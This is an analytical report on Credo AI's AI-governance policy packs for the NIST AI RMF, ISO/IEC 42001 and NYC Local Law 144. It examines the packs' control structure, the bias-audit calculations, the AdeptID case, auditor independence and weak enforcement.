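# Credo AI's policy packs for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and New York City's Local Law 144

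## What a policy pack is and how it turns a rule into controls

Credo AI is a US company that sells software for AI governance, which means keeping track of the AI systems an organisation uses, their risks and the rules that apply to them. It sells mainly to large enterprises. Its founder, Navrina Singh, names Mastercard and Cisco among its customers in *Credo AI and IBM Empowering Trustworthy AI through OEM Collaboration* (2025). A customer registers each application of AI as a "use case". A tool that ranks job applicants would be one use case, even if it runs several models. The customer can then attach "policy packs" to the use case. Each pack restates one law, standard or company policy as a list of required measures and the evidence that would prove they are in place.

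Credo AI uses the same policy pack format for three texts that differ sharply in force. New York City's Local Law 144 is binding. It requires software that helps decide who gets hired or promoted in the city to undergo an independent bias audit every year, and a summary of the audit must be public. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and recurring processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. An outside body can certify a company against it.

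### The parts of a pack

Credo AI coined the term "policy pack". Its marketing page *Comprehensive global Policy Intelligence* describes packs as checklists of actionable steps created by the company's own policy, legal and technical experts. Credo AI's *Policy Pack Builder Tutorial* explains more fully what goes into a pack. It is a guide for customers' administrators, who can build their own packs or copy and edit the ready-made ones.

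A pack has three levels. The top level is the pack itself, which has a unique key, a name, a description, a provider and, optionally, an effective date. The second level is the pack's controls, which are actions or measures that must be in place, such as testing a model for bias. The third level is each control's evidence requirements, the items a user must supply to satisfy that control. The product calls these just "Requirements", which is easy to confuse with the requirements of the law.

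Controls come in two types. A use-case control needs one set of evidence for the whole application, while a model control needs a separate set for every model registered under the use case.

Credo AI's older *Control Library* has examples of both model and use-case controls. CTRL-FB2 is a model control under which methods to evaluate potential harmful bias of the model "should be defined and performed". It has four evidence requirements, so an applicant-ranking tool with three models would need twelve items of evidence for this control alone. CTRL-FB4 is a use-case control that calls for a documented plan for monitoring bias. It has one evidence requirement, so the tool would need only one item however many models it contains. Excluding a stray test entry, the library has 50 controls, of which four are model controls.

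CTRL-FB2 also does not specify a metric, the groups to compare or the level of disparity that would count as a failure. A company could satisfy the wording with a weak method if it documented the method properly. Any more precise criteria must be in the control's evidence requirements, but the library shows only how many there are, not their text.

Evidence can take seven forms: free text, a selection from a list, an uploaded file, a metric, a statistical test, a data table, or a yes/no answer. Some are much weaker proof than others. A yes/no answer only records someone's assertion, whereas a reviewer can compare a metric with a threshold.

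Administrators can set optional thresholds, and Credo AI's *Release Notes* for version 18.2 distinguish two kinds. Mathematical bounds mark the range of values that make sense. If another program submits a value outside that range through the API (the interface for exchanging data with the platform), the API rejects it with an error. Governance bounds divide the permitted range into named and coloured bands. For accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, mathematical bounds would catch someone who sends 93 instead of 0.93, and governance bounds might colour everything below 0.8 red. Credo AI mentions automatic rejection only for mathematical bounds, so a red value would still enter the record, and a person would have to deal with it. The cutoff between red and green has legal weight only where the law sets the number.

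### From attachment to report

Each pack can carry metadata on the domains, industries and regions it concerns, and each use case has similar fields. According to its glossary, Credo AI recommends packs based on a use case's domain, region, industry and type of AI. Customers can also automate attachment through an intake questionnaire about where, how and why the system will run, with certain answers triggering the attachment of a pack. *Working with Policy Packs* shows how developers can attach and remove packs in code. The recommendations and triggers depend on the information people enter, so they may not bring up the New York pack if nobody records that a hiring tool will screen candidates there.

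Once a policy pack is attached to a use case, its controls enter that use case's compliance plan. A separate risk plan contains the controls the team has chosen to mitigate particular risks. Together, the two plans make up the Governance Plan, which fills in automatically as the team works. Credo AI's *Governance Plan Documentation* advises giving every relevant control an owner and a due date.

From version 18.2 onwards, an assigned control starts as "In Progress" and moves to "Ready for Validation" when someone has provided the evidence. A reviewer then examines the evidence and, if satisfied, sets the control to "Completed". A reviewer or administrator can also mark a control "Cancelled" at any point if it is no longer relevant to the use case. Customers' software can now also write evidence for controls directly into the platform, as Tripathi (2026) announced in August in *Credo AI SDK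 1.2*.

Reviewers can also approve the Governance Plan as a whole, reject it or request changes, and the platform logs what everyone did. At the end, it can generate a report on the use case's compliance with a particular pack. The packs supply the report templates, according to the entry for Credo AI's platform in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

"Completed" therefore means that a reviewer assigned by the customer found the evidence satisfactory, though a regulator or outside auditor may not have seen it. "Cancelled" also depends on someone's judgement, and that judgement may matter more because it can remove an obligation from the list. An auditor can at least see the cancellation later in the log.

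Credo AI advertises on its page about the Policy Center, the part of the platform that holds the packs, that policies apply at runtime, while the AI systems operate. The tutorial and the release notes describe a more modest workflow, in which people or programs supply evidence, the software checks some numbers against bounds, and a person signs off.

### From legal text to control

The workflow takes the list of controls as given. Credo AI's most detailed public account of how to derive such a list from a statute is *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025), a research paper by three of its staff. It proposes mapping every law and every risk to one shared set of controls. A company subject to several laws that all require documentation of training data could then document the data once.

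The Unified Control Framework (UCF) starts by breaking a law into policy requirements. Each policy requirement restates one obligation in simpler language and cites the passage it comes from. The authors call this a "shallow transformation" of the legal text. It states what an organisation must achieve but not how. The next step is to find the smallest set of controls that would meet the requirement. Because the controls are deliberately general, each one then needs a "configuration", a set of specific tasks that adapt it to one use case and the rules that apply there. A task might be to produce a document, set up a monitoring system, or measure a metric on a particular dataset. The tasks should be concrete enough for an auditor to check.

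The paper's worked example is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. That obligation becomes a policy requirement, which maps to the control "Establish AI system documentation framework". The same control supports the documentation duties in ISO/IEC 42001 and Colorado's AI law, and it mitigates risks such as an opaque system architecture. Local Law 144 is harder to fit because it maps to a general control on fairness testing, and only the configuration adds the disparate impact calculation the law requires.

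Most of the legal detail is therefore in the configuration, where the paper offers the least help. Eisenberg and colleagues say a precise method for constructing configurations is outside the paper's scope and leave the task to the "governor", the person in charge of governing the use case. They instead wrote generic guidance for each control. For access controls, a simplified version lists five actions, from written policies to regular reviews, and matching evidence such as configuration files and audit logs. This guidance is useful to a team that has never implemented the control, but it does not explain what a specific law requires.

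The library began with 50 risk scenarios. The authors wrote at least one control for each, which produced more than 100 drafts. Many overlapped, and merging them left 41 controls, each addressing about four scenarios on average. The authors used language models for much of the work. Claude grouped similar risk descriptions, helped fill gaps and scored the results for qualities such as clarity. For the implementation guidance, the authors prompted Claude and GPT-4o in parallel and merged the two drafts by hand.

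The human checking was largely internal. Six employees of an AI governance company, whom the authors elsewhere call colleagues and internal staff, gave interviews about the risk taxonomy. A seventh person joined the panel for the guidance, and one to three panel members reviewed the text for each control. The authors also thank experts at Credo AI's customers for joining user research, but concede that they did not systematically survey practitioners inside enterprises.

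They tried the framework on one law, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which places duties on those who develop or deploy high-risk AI systems. They report that the existing controls covered 13 of 14 requirements. The gap was a deployer's duty to disclose that a system has caused algorithmic discrimination. The library had incident controls for content violations and privacy breaches but no general one, so they added a 42nd control for incident response. However, the description of their method and their appendix both give twelve requirements, eight for deployers and four for developers, which would make the score 11 of 12. The difference matters little because one requirement lacked a control on either count.

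The value of a score like this is less clear. The authors wrote the requirements and the controls and did the matching themselves. A high score is also not very surprising with controls this broad, because ten of the 42 cover all twelve requirements in the appendix. Colorado's mandatory impact assessment, for example, maps to a control on societal impact, which in its general form covers effects on employment, economic systems, power and culture. Whatever the Act prescribes for the assessment has to be added through the configuration. The test is decent evidence that the library's headings leave out few topics, but it doesn't show whether a company that completed those ten controls would comply with the Act.

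Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently assessed compliance under the framework, and they call third-party evaluation "critical". They also acknowledge that they have no measure of how much any control reduces a risk, and that they offer one way to meet each policy requirement when several may be valid. The lack of independent compliance assessment probably matters most to a buyer of policy packs.

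### Whether the packs use the shared controls

The UCF is a method described in a paper, and Credo AI does not necessarily build its packs that way. The company did adopt the paper's library in its platform. According to Credo AI's *Release Notes* (2025) for version 17.0, dated 3 April, it replaced its old risk scenarios and "standalone" controls with 42 controls and 50 risk scenarios, the same figures as in the paper. CTRL-FB2 in the old library was a single sentence, while the paper's control on fairness testing before deployment at least mentions test datasets, metric definitions and comparisons across demographic groups.

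Policy packs were still separate from the new library in version 17.0. Credo AI wrote when it introduced the library that the same controls would "eventually" serve regulatory compliance as well, which implies that at that point they served only to mitigate risks. The company's glossary also separates the two, with different entries for "Mitigation Control" and "Policy Pack Control".

The policy packs may well draw on the shared controls by now, but Credo AI has not publicly confirmed it. Neither the notes for version 18.2 nor Credo AI's *Release Notes* for version 19.0 announce such a change. The closest thing to an announcement came on 13 March 2026, when Eisenberg and Sanders (2026), in *AI Governance Intelligence, Unified and Free*, presented the Harmonized Controls Framework (HCF), a larger map of regulations, risks and controls. They write that every control in the HCF links back to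 the policy requirements it satisfies, which is the connection the company had promised a year earlier. But they are describing the AI Governance Insights Hub, a free reference site that runs on the HCF, and they do not mention policy packs. The developer documentation describes packs as collections of "policy controls" and does not refer to a shared library. Until Credo AI confirms the change, neither the UCF paper nor the Hub is a reliable guide to what a given pack contains.

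The HCF is much bigger than the UCF. Eisenberg and Sanders count over 100 regulations, 80 risk scenarios and over 100 controls. Other company pages give different totals, perhaps because they date from different months. Credo AI's *The AI Governance Advisory and Platform Behind the World's Most Trusted Enterprises* lists 160+ policies and 110+ controls, while a page for the Hub lists 166+ of each. Visitors to the Hub can also vote on whether a control works in practice and how hard it is to implement. These votes partly provide the measure of effectiveness that the UCF lacks, although they record opinions and don't measure reductions in harm.

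### How customers obtain packs

Ready-made packs come with a customer's account, though some are available only on request, and administrators can add custom ones. When Credo AI released two packs for the Colorado AI Act in February 2025, its *Release Notes* (2025) for version 15.2 directed interested customers to their Customer Success Manager. The same notes said the EU AI Act packs would update automatically for customers who already had them. Customers who host the software themselves must sync their licence file to receive new and revised packs, according to Credo AI's installation notes. A customer that has copied and edited a pack probably has to add later changes by hand, since the tutorial mentions no link between a copy and its original.

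IBM has resold the packs since April 2025 as Compliance Accelerators, an add-on to its AI governance product, watsonx.governance. In announcing the deal, Singh gave the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework as examples but did not mention Local Law 144.

IBM's *Compliance Accelerators*, a second possible source on what the packs contain, describes only their outer structure, which consists of "compliance plans" that group "obligations", with defined evidence requirements and regular updates, in a data feed that customers import. It names the NIST framework and ISO 42001 but lists no obligations from either, and it does not mention Local Law 144. IBM refers readers to their account representative for technical specifications.

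Credo AI promises on its sales page that every system "stays provably compliant". But below Singh's announcement and its other posts about the platform and the Hub, the company says that the information is not legal advice and that readers are solely responsible for consulting an attorney. That disclaimer covers only the posts, and a customer's contract may have other terms. Still, it matches how the product works, since Credo AI supplies the list of controls and the customer decides which packs apply, which controls to cancel and when the evidence is good enough.

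## The Local Law 144 pack: a bias audit for hiring tools

Local Law 144 is the most exact of the three texts because the city prescribes the calculations. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs). According to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an AEDT is software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement when an employer screens people for jobs or promotions.

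DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows the phrase "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the output and an interview equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law. Because the same product can be an AEDT at one company and not at another, its vendor alone can't determine whether the law covers it.

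Where the law applies, an employer may use the tool only if the independent audit is no more than a year old. The employer must post a public summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for every category and the date it began using the tool. The summary must stay up for six months after the last use. At least ten business days before using an AEDT, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use one and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if available, but the rule does not require the employer to offer an alternative process.

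### The calculations

The auditor starts with a rate for each category of people. Tools that select candidates or sort them into groups need a selection rate, and tools that score candidates need a scoring rate:

- Selection rate = people in the category who move forward (or receive a given classification) ÷ people in the category who applied
- Scoring rate = people in the category who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the category
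- Impact ratio = the category's rate ÷ the rate of the category with the highest rate

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 120 of the men and 66 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%. Men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00, and the ratio for women is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73.

The auditor repeats this for race and ethnicity, then for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. The combinations can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broad categories. In DCWP's illustrative audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. That sample includes only 12 Asian women, though, three of whom scored above the median.

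In a small category, a single selection can change the impact ratio substantially. In DCWP's other illustration, a résumé-screening tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The summary must then include a justification for the exclusion, along with the category's size and rate.

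The scoring rate has a different weakness because it ignores how far above the median anyone scores. Holistic AI, another company in the field, raised a version of this problem in its comments on the second draft, listed on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, warning that certain score distributions could make the metric misleading. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But the ten best scores could all belong to men, and an employer that interviewed only the top ten would then interview no women.

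The audit data should come from real use of the tool. Several employers can share one audit, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on the shared audit only if it contributed its own data. Auditors can use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, leaves both the meaning of "statistically significant" and the quality of test data largely to the auditor, but it forbids using software to guess applicants' sex or race. Auditors leave people whose category is unknown out of the ratios, and the summary gives their number.

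### No pass mark

The law sets no consequence for a bad ratio. In its answers, DCWP says the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results. The employer in the invented example could publish its ratio of 0.73 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might still be violating federal, state or city discrimination law. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

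People usually think of 0.8 as the benchmark. Thakur (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, traces it to the four-fifths rule in the federal guidelines on employee selection and contrasts that rule with the city's law, which sets no threshold.

A customer who uses Credo AI's coloured governance bounds to turn every ratio below 0.8 red is therefore adding its own policy. That may be sensible, since a low ratio is a warning sign for discrimination claims. But a red ratio would not be a breach of Local Law 144, and an employer whose ratios were all green would still break the law if its audit were 13 months old. The platform's mathematical bounds fit this law better. An impact ratio can't exceed 1, since the denominator is the highest rate, so bounds of 0 and 1 would catch a value of 1.2 caused by dividing by the wrong group's rate.

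In comments to DCWP in June 2022, Credo AI (2022) warned that auditors might only check outcomes against the four-fifths rule, which the company considered too simplistic to protect candidates. It also asked the city to define a bias audit, specify the contents of the public summary, and add disability, age and sexual orientation to the categories. The final rule did the first two. The audit still covers only sex, race and ethnicity, which is why *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study of the law, prefers the term "disparate impact audit".

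### What a pack for this law would have to hold

Credo AI's *Request a Demo of NYC Local Law No. 144 Policy Pack* advertises assessments of models, datasets and use cases against "modular requirements specific to the law", but does not list the pack's controls. Eisenberg and colleagues map the law to a fairness-testing control, which gives only a partial idea of them.

That control covers only one of the law's main duties, even when it is configured to include the disparate-impact calculation. The table below lists these duties and the kind of evidence that would show an employer had met each one.

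| Duty under the law and rule | Evidence that would show it | Who is placed to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit no more than a year old | Dated audit report | Auditor |
| Rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and their combinations | Data table with counts and unknowns | Auditor, using employers' or the vendor's data |
| Independent auditor | Contract and a statement of interests | Auditor and whoever hired it |
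| Public summary and date of first use | Link to the live page | Employer |
| Notice ten business days ahead | Copy of the notice and the date it went out | Employer |
| Information on data type, source and retention | Website text, or replies to written requests | Employer |

Eisenberg and colleagues offer the mapping as an example, not a full breakdown of the law, so the pack may well cover the other duties with other controls. It needs those controls because a team could complete a fairness-testing control while its employer failed to notify any candidates.

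The rows also differ in how much software can help. Software can easily compute an impact ratio or flag an audit that is about to expire, but deciding whether an auditor is independent takes judgement about contracts and relationships. Auditor independence is the central issue in Credo AI's one detailed public example.

### The AdeptID case

AdeptID makes software that matches people to jobs. *Local Law No. 144* (Doria, 2023), a post on Credo AI's blog, describes how AdeptID used Credo AI's platform to assess a tool that identifies promising candidates for apprenticeship-based training and employment. The post appeared in February 2023, two months before enforcement of the law was then due to start.

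Credo AI's policy team first concluded that the law applied and that AdeptID needed an annual bias audit. Doria does not give the team's reasoning, and there are two reasons to doubt the conclusion. First, the statute puts the duty on employers and employment agencies, and DCWP later confirmed that a tool's vendor is not responsible for the audit. It was AdeptID's customers who needed the audit, as Doria acknowledges elsewhere in the post. Second, DCWP later said that the audit and notice duties cover only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so a tool that searches a pool of possible apprentices might fall outside the law.

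The two companies then built a custom policy pack that combined the legal requirements with AdeptID's own measures of bias and presented the results in a way that suited AdeptID's customers. AdeptID's data scientists used Lens, Credo AI's open-source framework for assessing models, to test performance and fairness. The platform turned the results into a standard Local Law 144 report that included AdeptID's extra measures. Credo AI's policy team also updated the pack to reflect the draft rules DCWP had issued in December 2022.

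Finally, Credo AI's staff reviewed the report. Doria calls this a "third-party review" and says it gave AdeptID recommendations for reducing bias and improving compliance. The post includes no selection rates, impact ratios or sample sizes, so readers can't tell what the tests found.

OECD's *Credo AI Policy Packs* (2024), a June entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, makes a stronger claim than the AdeptID account. It describes an unnamed "HR Startup" that achieved "full compliance with the LL-144 within two months". The startup is probably AdeptID, since both accounts concern a talent-matching company that used the pack and then had Credo AI review its report, and some of the wording is nearly identical. The catalogue accepts use cases from outside organisations, so the claim of full compliance probably came from Credo AI and should not count as an OECD finding.

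The entry is more careful about data. The startup had self-reported demographic data, which many organisations lack. Such data avoids the errors of guessing and is especially valuable here because DCWP bans inferred data. But the entry notes that people may withhold it to protect their privacy or because they fear discrimination, and that some answer inaccurately. If people who decline to answer fare differently from those who respond, the published ratios will be inaccurate, and the count of unknowns will show only how many people are missing.

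"Full compliance" is too strong a claim whatever the quality of the audit, because the startup could at most have given its customers a valid one. A vendor can publish the summary on its customers' behalf only if they link to it, and it doesn't control whether they notify candidates in time.

### Would the review count as an independent audit?

The final rule requires an auditor capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. It excludes anyone who has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either.

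DCWP adopted the rule in April 2023, after Doria's post, but the limits on auditors were already in the December 2022 draft. The first draft, from that September, was looser, and one commenter in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) observed that it did not require the auditor to be a separate legal entity from the vendor or the employer. Credo AI knew of the change, because an earlier post on its blog listed all three limits. The company also updated AdeptID's pack for the December draft.

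AdeptID's data scientists could not serve as the auditors because they worked for the vendor. DCWP's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) says that a business that uses or develops the tool can't conduct the audit either. Whether the audit was independent therefore depends on whether Credo AI's review was enough.

There is a reasonable case that it was. DCWP allows a vendor to commission an audit of its own tool and to coordinate data collection. Credo AI did not make or sell the matching tool, and its staff did not work for AdeptID. AdeptID was a paying customer, but auditors normally charge the companies they audit, and hardly anyone would qualify if an ordinary fee counted as a financial interest. The required calculations are also simple enough that a reviewer with the underlying data could check all of them, so on this view it matters little who ran them first.

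There are reasons to doubt that Credo AI's review was the "impartial evaluation" the statute requires. Doria says that Credo AI reviewed the assessment report, but she does not say that it examined the underlying data or repeated the calculations. Checking a report involves less than the statute requires. Credo AI had also supplied the testing software, helped build the custom pack and advised on compliance, so it was partly reviewing its own work. If AdeptID changed its model in response to the recommendations, Credo AI might also count as having been involved in developing the tool by the next annual audit.

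The case against is stronger. The rule doesn't mention software suppliers, and a thorough re-examination by Credo AI might have satisfied DCWP, but the published account does not describe one. The account supports the claim that AdeptID tested its tool and got useful outside comments, but it does not establish that the company obtained an independent bias audit, let alone that it fully complied with the law.

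In its 2022 comments, Credo AI argued that an auditor who sets the rules of an audit and then applies them has a conflict of interest, and that someone outside both the vendor and the employer should write the rules. It also asked whether a large accounting firm would have to separate its advisory work from its auditing. In the AdeptID case, the city had drafted the minimum calculations, but the vendor and its adviser chose the additional measures, and the adviser did the review.

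A customer can avoid the problem by hiring a separate auditor and using the pack to prepare the data and store the report. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors to choose from, though, whereas a company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification can look for an accredited body.

### Enforcement and the demand for the pack

For the law's first two years, an employer with a doubtful audit faced little risk of enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP had neither used its own enforcement workbook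 nor consulted the city's technology office.

Some of the 17 potential violations concerned the auditor's independence, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a summary from a consultancy that offers help with such audits. Others concerned the quality of the audit, its data and methods, or how the company had posted it. The city has not confirmed these violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the figure does not measure how many employers used an AEDT and published nothing.

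*Null Compliance* had already pointed out that few employers posted audits. A missing audit is hard to interpret because the employer may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool has too little influence on decisions to be covered. Thakur makes the related criticism that the definition leaves employers too much discretion.

The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

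DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and make more use of the technology office's expertise. But Timko and Schmidt write that it declined to look for violations proactively, research why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations.

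The city has since taken a harder line, at least in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports in November that DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their AEDTs, although much of its alert is about pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* likewise describes an emphasis on enforcing existing laws. The rules for bias audits appear unchanged. In August 2026 DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's main page on the law, mentioned no amendment. A separate measure, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), only orders research into how such tools affect employees.

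Weak enforcement probably reduces demand for the pack among employers. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost up to $546,500, before any penalties for missing notices. Fines of that size would justify buying compliance software if they were likely, but a company that expects no inspection may see more risk in publishing a poor impact ratio that plaintiffs and journalists could find.

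Vendors have a better reason to buy, because an employer is liable for using an unaudited tool and may demand an audit before it signs a contract, even if a fine is unlikely. AdeptID, for example, sought help to reassure its customers.

Newer state laws are moving away from New York's model. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of them and warns employers not to assume that little visible enforcement means low legal risk. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect on employment decisions and has required notice to employees, though the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but no bias audit, and its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. The tests in the New York pack would still be useful in both states,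 but a company would need new controls for the notices and would have no annual audit to file.

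## The NIST AI RMF pack: a voluntary framework as a checklist

NIST developed the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and released it on 26 January 2023. Companies are generally free to ignore it, and unlike New York's rules for bias audits, it prescribes no formula. NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes it as an aid to considering trustworthiness when designing, developing, using and evaluating AI.

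The core of the framework has four functions:

- Govern: set the policies, roles and accountability for managing AI risks across the organisation.
- Map: establish what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could harm.
- Measure: test and track the risks identified under Map.
- Manage: decide which risks to act on, and act.

Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories that describe outcomes. One outcome under Govern is that the organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems. In a companion Playbook, NIST suggests actions for each outcome, such as naming a team to maintain the inventory and deciding which systems belong in it. The Playbook also lists questions that the organisation can answer in its documentation.

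A policy pack can use the framework's outcomes as controls and the Playbook's questions as evidence requirements. The Playbook's actions are suggestions, and NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes a framework that organisations can put into practice "in varying degrees and capacities". But an unfinished item in a compliance plan looks like a failure, even if the organisation had a good reason to skip it.

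### What the pack covers

Credo AI announced its packs for the framework in 2023. They take each use case through the framework's Map, Measure and Manage functions, collect technical and process evidence, and add human reviews at critical stages of development. The announcement quotes Amanda Muller of Northrop Grumman, a defence company and Credo AI customer, who said the framework provides a "foundation of what to do". Her comment, made at a webinar that February, does not assess how well the pack worked.

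The announcement leaves Govern out of the steps. The framework contains a reason for this. NIST writes that organisations can apply the other three functions to particular systems, while Govern applies throughout their risk management. For example, a whistleblower policy, which the Playbook suggests under Govern, would normally cover every system a company runs.

A year later, Fuelle, Eisenberg and Gamboa (2024) wrote in *Credo AI Joins New NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium* that enterprises could use the platform to "map, measure, manage, and govern their AI use cases". This description includes all four functions but still applies them to individual use cases. Credo AI's public descriptions of the pack do not explain how it now handles company-wide outcomes.

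If the pack repeats the Govern controls for every use case, a company with 40 use cases might have to file the same whistleblower policy 40 times, unless the platform lets use cases share evidence. A customer could instead register one artificial "use case" to represent the whole organisation. The platform also partly achieves some Govern outcomes without any pack, because its register of use cases is an inventory. However, that inventory includes only what people have registered, and NIST warns that a partial inventory may not be as valuable as a full one.

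### From a fairness outcome to evidence

Credo AI does not publish the pack's full text, so the example below is a reconstruction. It starts from Measure 2.11, the framework's subcategory on fairness, which calls for the organisation to evaluate the fairness and bias concerns it identified under the Map function and document the results.

A plausible control would be: "Test the model for unfair differences between groups before release, and record the results." It would be a model control, since two models in one application can have different biases. The evidence requirements might look like this:

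| Evidence requirement | Form | Choice NIST leaves open | Who would probably make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the model could treat unfairly | Text | Which groups to compare | Product and legal teams, ideally after consulting the people affected |
| Fairness metric, with reasons | Selection and text | How to define fairness | Data scientists and compliance staff |
| Results and sample size for each group | Data table | How large a gap is acceptable | The executive responsible for the use case, with compliance staff |
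| Response to the results | File | Whether to fix, restrict or accept the model | The control's owner, subject to review |

The choice of metric can determine whether a model looks fair. Suppose a bank tests a credit model on 2,000 past loans, 1,000 to group A and 1,000 to group B. In group A, 800 borrowers repaid, and in group B, 500 did. In both groups the model would approve 90% of the people who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted. That comes to 760 people in group A (720 + 40) and 550 in group B (450 + 100).

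The ratio is 55 ÷ 76, or 0.72, if the bank compares overall approval rates, as in New York's formula, and 90 ÷ 90, or 1.00, if it compares approval rates among people who repaid. With a threshold of 0.8, the model fails the first test and passes the second. Either test would satisfy the control as worded, and the outcome doesn't prohibit the bank from running both and filing the better number.

A pack could make that harder by requiring the team to record its metric and threshold before the test. In comments to NIST in September 2021, when the agency was starting work on the framework, Credo AI (2021) listed "precommitment to evaluation standards" among the neglected aspects of AI risk. It also described choosing evaluation criteria as a very manual process in which business, compliance and technical staff have to agree and power within the organisation matters.

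The law limits some of these choices. The Playbook notes that legal contexts differ in how they treat tests for disparate impact, and that some methods of reducing bias use demographic information and could conflict with bans on intentional discrimination. If the bank wanted to raise the 0.72 by setting a lower approval threshold for group B, it would need legal advice first, since completing the fairness control would be no defence if the fix were illegal.

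### Which adoption problems a pack can solve

In its 2023 announcement, Credo AI lists four difficulties that organisations have with the framework: unclear responsibilities, little guidance for specific uses, a lack of expertise, and no example text or templates. Credo AI sells a remedy for all four, so it has an interest in stressing them, but they are plausible for a framework meant to suit every sector.

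Templates are the easiest thing for a pack to supply. They give a programme manager who has never written about "socio-technical risks" a prompt and an example to work from. But teams may copy the example, and a reviewer who sees the same competent paragraph in ten use cases will struggle to tell which teams thought about their own system.

A pack can also help with roles, because every control can have an owner and a due date, but it can't supply the people to fill them. Credo AI says the problem is worst for small businesses without in-house resources. In such a company, one person may own every control.

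Credo AI suggested tailoring the framework to each kind of use, since credit-risk models at different banks, for example, probably share many risks. One general NIST pack would not be tailored this way, though customers can edit a copy. NIST is also producing more specific guidance, called profiles. It published a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in July 2024 and a concept note for one on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

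A pack is least able to make up for a lack of expertise. Credo AI says companies need people who know the industry and people who know responsible AI. Some of that knowledge can go into the wording of controls, but someone still has to notice that the bank in the example chose a flattering metric. In its 2021 comments, the company called translation between technical and non-technical staff the single most important challenge facing AI. A shared record of evidence helps by giving the two groups something to discuss, but a compliance officer who does not understand the metric can still approve it.

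### The generative AI controls

Credo AI's largest response to the demand for specific guidance came in June 2024, when Shattuck and Stewart (2024), in *Announcing the World’s Largest GenAI Risk and Controls Library*, announced more than 400 new controls for generative AI. These brought the company's library to nearly 700 risk scenarios and corresponding controls. The new controls drew on the draft of NIST's generative AI profile, released that April. Credo AI had belonged to the working group behind the profile, along with more than 2,500 other members.

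In Credo AI's press release, Singh said the profile and ISO 42001 "demand precise and individualized governance", but the profile proposes actions from which organisations can choose. It was also still a draft when Credo AI made its announcement, and NIST released the final version seven weeks later, on 26 July. Any differences from the draft would have required changes to the controls.

These controls belonged to the risk library, not the policy packs, so they are weak evidence of what the NIST pack contains. The number of controls also means little, because the company replaced its standalone controls with 42 broad ones ten months later. A customer would learn more from seeing how one control deals with a particular risk, such as a chatbot inventing the terms of an insurance policy.

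### "Complete" compliance

Credo AI's product page *Comply with emerging regulations* promises "Complete Risk Management Framework compliance with automated controls mapping". The company's request page for the pack offers customers the ability to "demonstrate compliance".

No official test determines whether a company has earned this description, because NIST does not certify organisations against the AI RMF and sets no minimum score or list of mandatory outcomes. "Complete" could reasonably mean that the pack has a control for every subcategory, which is a claim about the pack, or that a customer has completed every control, which depends on the customer's choices and its reviewers' standards. The bank could be complete in the second sense with either of its two ratios. "Automated controls mapping" adds little, because linking a control to a NIST outcome does not verify that the outcome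 has been achieved.

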